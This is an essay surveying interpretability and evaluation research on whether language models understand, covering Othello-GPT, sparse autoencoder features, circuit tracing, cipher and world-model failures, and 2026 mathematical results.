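Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for a representation of the Othello board in a network trained only on sequences of moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nothing in the data showed that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were neighbours.

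On new games, the network's first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers excluded one of the four possible opening moves from the training games, which removed about a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to tell whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe applied to an untrained network.

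To test whether the network used this information about the board, they altered its internal state until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the alteration and 0.12 after it, counting both illegal moves included and legal moves left out. The method worked equally well for positions that can't arise in legal play, so the network couldn't have learned the answers from games that reached them. For those positions, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06.

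The successful probes were non-linear, and linear ones had error rates of at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes failed because they were trained to predict a disc's colour, while the network records whether the disc belongs to the player about to move. Let a be 1 if the disc belongs to that player and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black when a × t = 1. A linear probe can add a and t but can't multiply them, so it can't work out the colour even if the state contains both numbers. Its accuracy of 75% is about what it would get by recognising the empty squares and guessing the colours of the discs. A linear probe trained to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead was right about 99.6% of squares. The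 researchers could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a direction to the state, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

The network doesn't always use its representation of the board to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it often identified them in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Most of the empty squares may be legal by then, so simpler rules could be enough. But altering the board representation late in the game still changed the predicted moves, so the network was using both methods.

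Research that Millière and Buckner cite suggests that Othello-GPT keeps track of the board by combining many local rules, rather than by updating the board after every move as a person would. A transformer that updated it move by move would need a layer for each move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. One neuron, for example, responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. The neuron responds regardless of whose discs were there, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the result. Detecting the same pattern elsewhere on the board takes other neurons. The evidence doesn't rule out a more general procedure alongside these rules.

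Othello-GPT does well if understanding is a grasp of connections, because its internal states mirror the relations between squares and discs, and its success depends on those states. It also gives the right moves when someone changes its internal board, which is close to what the causal account requires. It does worse on the compression account, because a short program could state the rules of Othello once for the whole board. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence it uses its internal board to play out future moves, though its training rewarded legal moves, not winning ones.

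### What probes can invent and what they can miss

A common objection is that probes find what the investigator built into them. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that the result depends on the choice of probe and its training data, as well as on the model. *DirectProbe* (2021) goes further and calls trained probes unreliable. The objection is serious for Othello because the list of moves determines the board, so a powerful enough probe could itself compute the board from any internal state of the model that preserved the moves.

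The untrained network is a good control for the possibility that the board exists only in the probe, since its states also preserve some information about the moves, and the probes did far worse on them. The experiments that altered the board are stronger evidence against it, because if the board existed only in the probe, there would be no reason to expect the network's moves to change to match the altered board.

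Probes have misled researchers, though. Levinstein and Herrmann, whose work Millière and Buckner describe, tested probes that were supposed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance on negations of the statements used to train them. They may have learned to recognise something like the simple positive sentences found on Wikipedia. Probes can also miss a representation that exists. Someone who tried only a linear probe for black and white in the Othello network could have concluded that it had no simple representation of the board.

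### The Golden Gate Bridge

One way to reduce the investigator's influence is to let an automatic procedure find the features. This is harder than inspecting neurons one at a time, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so their directions have to overlap. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rewrites each internal state as a sum:

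state ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the fixed direction for one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training reduces the sum's squared error plus a penalty on the total of the f's. The penalty keeps most of the f's at zero.

They applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million features, but 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at once. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the states, so a good deal of the model's activity was not captured by the dictionary.

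One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was the most active feature, on average, in the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in every language the researchers tried, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, though the researchers had built the dictionary from text alone. Another Claude model rated about 1,000 examples and judged that all the strong responses were to the bridge. Weak responses were often to other San Francisco landmarks or other bridges.

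*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature's name gives a false sense of security, because most of the feature's activations are unrelated to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues reply that the strongest activations have the most effect on what the model does. That is reasonable, but it means the name describes only the strongest activations. Templeton and colleagues also found it difficult to measure how often the feature misses text about the bridge.

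Anthropic's researchers then fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model usually answers that it doesn't have one, but with the feature amplified it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version altered this way, and its *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's answers began to focus on the bridge. This shows that the feature can control what the model writes. It is weaker evidence about the feature's ordinary role, because no normal text would push it to ten times its maximum.

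One feature for computer code responded to the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in directions written in English. It also responded to other errors, such as division by zero. When the researchers amplified it, the model invented an error message for correct code. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

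The other responded to functions that add, whatever their names, including one that only called another function that added. When the researchers forced it on while the model processed a function that multiplies, the model gave 3 as the result for 1 and 2 and described the function as returning their sum. The wrong state, which the researchers had caused, thus led to a matching wrong answer.

These results best support Strevens's idea that grasping a property means being able to recognise instances of it, and what Beckmann and Queloz call conceptual understanding. They don't yet show how the model gets from one feature to another.

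### Following an answer through Claude

To trace those steps, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues replaced parts of a model with a more readable substitute in *Circuit Tracing*. It uses features instead of neurons in the feed-forward steps and copies the original model's attention patterns. Researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones and draw the result as a graph. Because the graph describes the substitute, they test it by suppressing or activating the same features in the original model and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

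Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, using 30 million features. They asked it to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, as it would if the model had memorised the pair, but it also contained a path from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the two-step path, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would have no Texas step to replace.

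They found similar steps in the case of the pregnant woman with high blood pressure, where the model suggested asking about visual disturbances. Her symptoms had activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a rival diagnosis, were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits the rival diagnosis. Both this case and the Dallas one support the connection account, or the tier that Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding. They give less support to the causal account, because a model could connect preeclampsia with disturbed vision without representing that the disease causes the symptom.

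The same model also wrote a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and whose second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to improvise until it needed a rhyme. When they suppressed these features at the line break and activated one for "green", the predicted last word changed, but doing the same at other points had no effect.

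According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the model ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases in a separate test on 25 poems, though Lindsey and colleagues didn't document how strongly they had activated the features. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their dictionary lacked features for the rest, or the model sometimes doesn't plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that the models it studied began the second line with little planning. Near the end of the line, other features directed their attention back to the first line for the rhyme. A next-token predictor can therefore plan a rhyme, but not every model does so every time it writes one. This is better evidence that such a model can prepare for later words than it is for any account of understanding.

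Queloz and Beckmann describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 using two parallel routes. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ended in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are 10 apart, so this works as long as the estimate is off by less than 5.

This partly supports the compression account. The rule for last digits covers many sums, but the estimate relied on stored associations between sums and approximate answers. The finding fits the ability account less well, because the model's explanation when asked, that it had carried the one, did not match the method it had used.

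Anthropic's line-break study, which Scott Alexander cited against the "next-token predictor" label, also examined Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with a fixed line width, the model has to predict a line break when the next word won't fit, but its input doesn't include the lengths of the tokens. The researchers found that it adds up the lengths of the tokens on the line and records the total as a position along a curve in its internal states. Attention heads then twist this curve to compare the total with the line width, which gives an estimate of the space left. The model combines this estimate with the length of the next word. Altering these internal states changed the model's predictions, which shows that the count affects the output, and certain character sequences disrupted the count, which shows that it can be wrong. The finding also supports the compression account, because the same calculation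 works for many different lines.

Results this clear are not typical. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish successes. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. That quarter is also not a fair sample, because answers that a model reaches in a few simple steps are probably the easiest to read. The published cases are enough to refute the claim that a model trained on next-token prediction can only follow surface patterns, but not to estimate how many of its answers it reaches by other means.

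### One calculator, many circuits

Research from 2026 has found mechanisms that are more general than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but harder to identify precisely. Queloz and Beckmann report that Feucht and colleagues studied how the open model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is eight months after June?" Earlier work had found that models arrange the months on a circle with 12 positions, so the researchers expected the model to count around it. Instead, it added 8 and 6 to get 14, and later converted this to February. It used the same 28 neurons in one layer for months, days of the week, hours and ordinary sums.

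Like the small networks that learned modular addition, this calculator uses several circles at once, with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. On the circle of 5, the number 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19, but the circle of 20 separates them. The model uses this same calculator for sums, months, weekdays and hours. This is the best support so far from a general-purpose language model for the compression account. It also supports the ability account, because the same method works on questions that look quite different.

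Finding one such mechanism doesn't mean the model depends on it. Chen and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit, a small part of the network that could do a task with all other connections switched off. They repeated the search twenty times, each time discouraging reuse of the connections they had already found. Queloz and Beckmann report that the searches found several circuits with little overlap, and that no single connection was essential.

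A model can also compensate for damage. In an example from Queloz and Beckmann, GPT-2 has to finish a sentence in which John and Mary visit a shop and John hands someone a drink. It uses attention heads that copy "Mary", and if researchers suppress one of them, others in later layers take over. So if erasing a state changes the answer in the expected way, the model was probably using that state, but an unchanged answer doesn't show that it wasn't, because the model may have switched to a substitute. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that it is a fallacy to infer that a model lacks understanding in some case because a known good circuit was inactive there.

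### Whether the states are about the world

Beckmann and Queloz consider a reason to doubt that the Golden Gate feature is about the bridge, even if all these results are correct. A model that predicts text well has to compress it, and efficient compression produces internal variables that correlate with whatever gave rise to the text. We should therefore expect a correlate of the bridge whether or not the model has anything like our concept of it. They reply that this feature does more than correlate, because it helps to produce what the model writes. They also draw on Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that training gives some states the function of tracking things in the world.

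The first reply answers only part of the doubt. A state that tracked mentions and pictures of the bridge would control the model's writing in the same way as one that tracked the bridge itself, so amplifying the feature can't distinguish the two. This is the same problem as the frog's. The second reply could solve it, but it depends on a theory of function that Coelho Mollo and Millière apply mainly to post-training, and none of these experiments tested whether post-training gave the feature such a function.

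The doubt applies to only some of the findings. Whether a subject is singular or plural and how long a line is are facts about the text itself, and an Othello position follows from the list of moves. In these cases, the model has access to what its state would be about. Texas and preeclampsia are more like the bridge, since information about them reaches the model only through what people have recorded.

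Whether the preeclampsia features are about the disease or about what people have written about it may matter less to the doctor than to a philosopher. If the features respond to signs of the disease and lead the model to its other symptoms, they are equally useful to her either way, provided that what people have written is true.

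## Where correct answers come apart from understanding

The model that suggested asking about disturbed vision reached its answer through features for the right disease. A model can also reach a correct answer by a method that fails when the question changes slightly. Psychologists distinguish performance, what someone does on a test, from competence, the ability the test is meant to reveal. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models and describe a sceptical view that is more careful than the claim that models repeat stored text. On this view, models interpolate between their training examples, so they do well on questions close enough to those examples and become unreliable further away. Researchers have run several well-known experiments to find where models become unreliable.

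### Common ciphers and rare ones

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Anyone who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 by counting back can also decode a shift of 2. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, gave GPT-4 the same 100 sentences in all 25 possible shifts, each time stating the shift and including an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

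GPT-4 succeeded at decoding shift ciphers only with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are the most common on the web. Writers use 1 as the simplest example, Julius Caesar used 3, and people on message boards use 13. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". Its accuracy also depended on how probable the answer was. With a shift of 13, it got 51% right when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was a jumble of words.

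McCoy and colleagues had predicted this from the training objective. Bayes' rule gives

P(answer | coded text) ∝ P(coded text | answer) × P(answer)

In a cipher, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But if a network's decoding is uncertain, the first factor is above 0 for some wrong answers too. Suppose it is 10 times as large for the right sentence as for a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as common in ordinary writing. The wrong sentence then comes out 10 times as probable. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should make errors of this kind, not that GPT-4 carries out this calculation. They compare these errors to back pain, which people suffer partly because the human spine evolved in animals that walked on four legs.

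This is strong evidence that GPT-4 had no general rule for shift ciphers that it could reliably apply, so it fails the ability and compression tests for this task. The fact that tokens hide individual letters is a poor explanation for the failure, since GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of the words in a separate test.

Later models do much better, but they still do best on probable tasks and answers. In a 2024 follow-up, McCoy and colleagues tested o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It improved most on rare versions of common tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. GPT-4 had scored 3% on that task, compared with 76% when using first letters. But o1 was still more accurate, and needed less written reasoning, when the task or the answer was probable. A model that can run programs can avoid this problem with shift ciphers, because one short program decodes every shift.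 To write that program, the model also has to state the rule that GPT-4 seemed to lack.

### A street map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on taxi routes between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "N NW NE". One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with some noise, and a third from random walks. On new pairs of intersections, between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were drivable, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

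Legal moves are weak evidence of a map, however. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full. They therefore used a stricter test, which checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-route model 0.50.

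The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-route model's directions. Some streets ran in impossible directions, and others would have needed flyovers. A map drawn from true routes with errors added at the same rate looked much more like Manhattan, so occasional errors could not explain the impossible streets. To test detours, a program replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's moves with the legal move the model rated least likely. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and it fell to 6% when 10% of moves were replaced. Vafa told the Harvard Gazette that the model had no real conception of Manhattan and was in effect rebuilding the map at every turn.

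Two years later, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the random-route model and found an accurate map (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026). They could read off the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections they observed. They also edited the model's internal state to move the taxi to a different corner. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the right move from the new corner in most trials. A separate mechanism tracked the direction of the destination.

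The model made errors because it lost track of its position on the map. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions, so a weak signal for one intersection can activate another. The signal was weakest late in long rides that were still far from their destination, a situation that was rare in training but common in Vafa and colleagues' tests. When Beckmann and colleagues repeatedly strengthened the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the score for matching continuations rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Narrower networks trained on random routes confused intersections less often and handled detours better.

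This overturns the original conclusion for one model out of three. In the two that learned from shortest routes, fewer than a fifth of the intersections met the same 90% standard, and probes recovered fewer than a quarter of the street connections. The model that was best at finding the shortest route had one of the worst maps. Even the model with the good map didn't score close to 1 for matching continuations, so a driver facing a series of detours would still have reason to distrust its directions.

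### Planets without gravity

Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing about gravity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits gets as far as Newton. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best described its answers. The true law is

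F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

where the m's are the masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When the researchers gave a simple method the true positions, velocities and masses, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network started with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned only an imprecise map of space, which made it hard to compute a force that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training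 to make the networks robust.

What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look. With 100 past positions available, the network's internal states encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. With only two, they encoded the gravitational force instead, and a linear probe accounted for 99.9% of its variation, compared with about 90% in the network with the longer view. Two positions are enough because, over a short time step Δt,

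next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position − (GM ÷ r³) × current position × (Δt)²

Here the positions are measured from the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun.

The network that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, because errors in any one position affected it less. This counts against Sutskever's argument that better prediction means better understanding. On the causal account, learning Newton's law is better because it can be used to work out what would happen if the sun were heavier, but training for accuracy favoured Kepler's ellipses. The evidence comes only from probes, though, and Liu and colleagues did not alter the networks' internal states to test whether the networks used what the probes found.

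Vafa and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general-purpose models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, without saying that these ten numbers were forces, and told it to fill in the other 440. Most of the answers were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so the difficulty was recognising that it applied. But the test was small and disguised the question, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on purpose-built networks.

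### Definitions that don't carry over

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), is about a gap between stating a rule and using it. The title refers to the fake village fronts that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great. As Queloz and Beckmann recount, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. But when asked to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When the researchers asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly said that they don't.

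Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and about 94% of the definitions were correct. Models that had defined a concept correctly still failed about 40% of the tasks that required them to produce or edit an example of it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this undermines exams as tests of models. A few questions are enough to test a student because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and examiners choose questions that catch those misunderstandings. If models misunderstand in other ways, correct answers to the same questions are much weaker evidence of understanding.

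The rhyme case doesn't count as understanding on the connection account, because the model's answers didn't fit together. It is less clear that nothing lay behind its correct explanation. GPT-4o could both explain the rule and detect that it had been broken, which takes more than a memorised definition. A reasoning model can use that ability to detect errors to repair its first draft before anyone sees it, which may remove the visible failure without connecting the two abilities more closely inside the network.

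### Puzzles that only get longer

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The method is the same for any number of discs, but n discs take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models solved small towers reliably and failed almost completely at around ten discs. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, though they hadn't reached their length limit. Giving them the method in the prompt hardly helped.

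Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), pointed out that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the longest towers needed more text than the models could output. When asked to write a program that prints the moves, models succeeded on towers they had failed before.

The objection about unsolvable puzzles is decisive for those puzzles, but the objection about length explains only some of the other failures. At roughly ten tokens a move, 15 discs would need more than 300,000 tokens, but ten discs would need only about 10,000, which was within the limit. Small slips better explain the failures at ten discs. A model that gets 99.5% of moves right will complete a seven-disc tower, which takes 127 moves, about half the time, and a ten-disc tower, which takes 1,023, less than 1% of the time. Many people who understand the puzzle would also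 make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves. The experiment shows that these models were unreliable at carrying out a long procedure, which matters to anyone who relies on them for one, but it doesn't show that they failed to understand the procedure, and the programs they wrote suggest that they did understand it.

### New results in mathematics

In these experiments, models fail on tasks that people consider easy. In 2026, models also solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and the answers could not have been in any training text.

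One of these problems is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős found that a suitable grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than n, and conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement does much better. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof.

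The Jacobian conjecture concerns rules that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length by adding and multiplying. For example, one such rule turns (x, y) into (x + y², y). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the rule stretches the space around each point, is 1 everywhere, and subtracting y² undoes the rule. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is a nonzero constant, another rule of the same type will undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had shown that this is false for lists of three or more numbers. Anyone can check it by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different lists give the same result. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

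So neither memory nor blind trial and error explains these results. Their other implications depend on what we mean by understanding. They are most impressive on the ability account, which requires success in new cases, and they would impress Turing's interrogator. They also show some understanding of the question in the everyday sense, since a model has to respond to the content of the conjecture to produce a counterexample that mathematicians would accept.

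The two results differ on the connection and compression accounts. Erdős's conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so refuting it takes a coherent argument that covers infinitely many cases. A single formula can refute the Jacobian conjecture, and someone could have the formula without any general idea of where it comes from. In Wei's terms, the formula explains why the conjecture is false, but a higher level of understanding requires an explanation of why such a formula exists. The word "digestion" in Tao's title suggests that mathematicians still had to find that explanation after checking the answer. The causal account explains little about either result, just as it explains little about why 91 isn't prime, and neither result is evidence about whether the model experienced anything.

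A sceptic can accept all of this and still argue that mathematics is a special case because it has reliable checks. Suppose a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 attempts. In 5,000 attempts it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one, and a checker can discard the rest. Much of the ability to tell good proofs from bad then lies in the checker. Models also get more training on problems with checkable answers than on most others. This is the best reply available, but one success in 1,000 is still far better than blind search would achieve, and mathematicians discard most of their ideas too. The results refute the claim that models can only fill gaps between answers they have seen. They don't help the doctor much, since she gets one answer and has no checker.

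### Many mechanisms at once

The same kind of system can settle a conjecture of Erdős's and fail to rhyme with "out". Queloz and Beckmann think this seems odd only because we expect understanding to have a single source, since people who can explain a method can usually also apply it and spot mistakes in it. They compare a language model to a jury whose members are replaced every morning. Each new panel, which stands for a layer of the network, reads the notes left by earlier panels and adds its own. The notes stand for the network's internal states. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner. Nobody presides, but the jury must end with one verdict, which stands for the next token. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition polyphony.

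On this account, a wrong answer can have several causes besides a lack of understanding:

- A good mechanism may stay inactive. Llama-3 has arithmetic shortcuts that respond only to certain ranges of numbers.
- It may be active but applied to the wrong situation, as when the taxi model lost its place on a correct map.
- Worse mechanisms may outvote it. In a study of matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.
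- The model may lack room to work, as when it has to answer without writing out any steps.

Correct answers can also mislead us about what a model understands. Researchers trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it did so reliably. But it relied partly on which actor the review named. Replacing that name with one associated with the opposite verdict often reversed its answer.

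Finding a poor method inside a model also leaves open whether the model understands the question. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good reason to doubt that the pupil understands the problem. But the rough estimate in Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition was also a crude shortcut, and it helped produce the right sum. Queloz and Beckmann therefore distinguish the depth of a model's understanding (how accurate and general its good mechanisms are) from its hold (how reliably those mechanisms determine what the model says).

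This account can be used to excuse any error, because a defender can always say that the model had a good mechanism that was inactive or overridden by other mechanisms. Checking that claim requires examining the inside of the network. Researchers did this for the taxi model, where they found the map, identified what went wrong and partly repaired it. Nobody has done this for GPT-4o's rhymes, so in that case the account offers possible explanations but no diagnosis. The account also doesn't reassure the doctor, who needs to know whether good mechanisms will control the next answer, not just whether they exist.

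### Human error as a yardstick

People's correct answers don't always reflect understanding either. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people whether conclusions followed from premises. People accepted 89% of valid arguments when the conclusion was believable but only 56% when it wasn't. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Psychologists call this a content effect, because the subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on the argument's form.

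Language models show a similar effect. Queloz and Beckmann describe research that found a circuit for judging whether an argument is valid, along with other mechanisms that respond to the argument's content and can override the circuit. A model is more likely to judge an argument valid if it concludes that apples are fruits than if it concludes that some apples are institutions. Most people would explain the 1983 results by saying that beliefs interfered with reasoning, not that humans have no grasp of logic. To be consistent, they must allow the same explanation for a model when the evidence supports it.

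In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) warn against two mistakes. The first is to overlook an obstacle that affects models but not people, and to conclude from the resulting failure that the model lacks competence. The errors about the transparent bag of popcorn, which Keller and Eisenmann discuss, are probably an example. The second is to dismiss a method because people don't use it. For example, adding months on several circles at once is a strange method, but it gives correct answers.

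Despite their warning, strange errors still matter. A person who can decode shifts of 1 and 3 can also decode a shift of 2, so GPT-4's failure shows that it worked differently from a person who counts back through the alphabet. If models work differently, we can't rely on the shortcuts we use to judge one another. A teacher who hears a student explain an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly can fairly assume that the student's own poem will rhyme, but has to see a model's poem to know whether it does.
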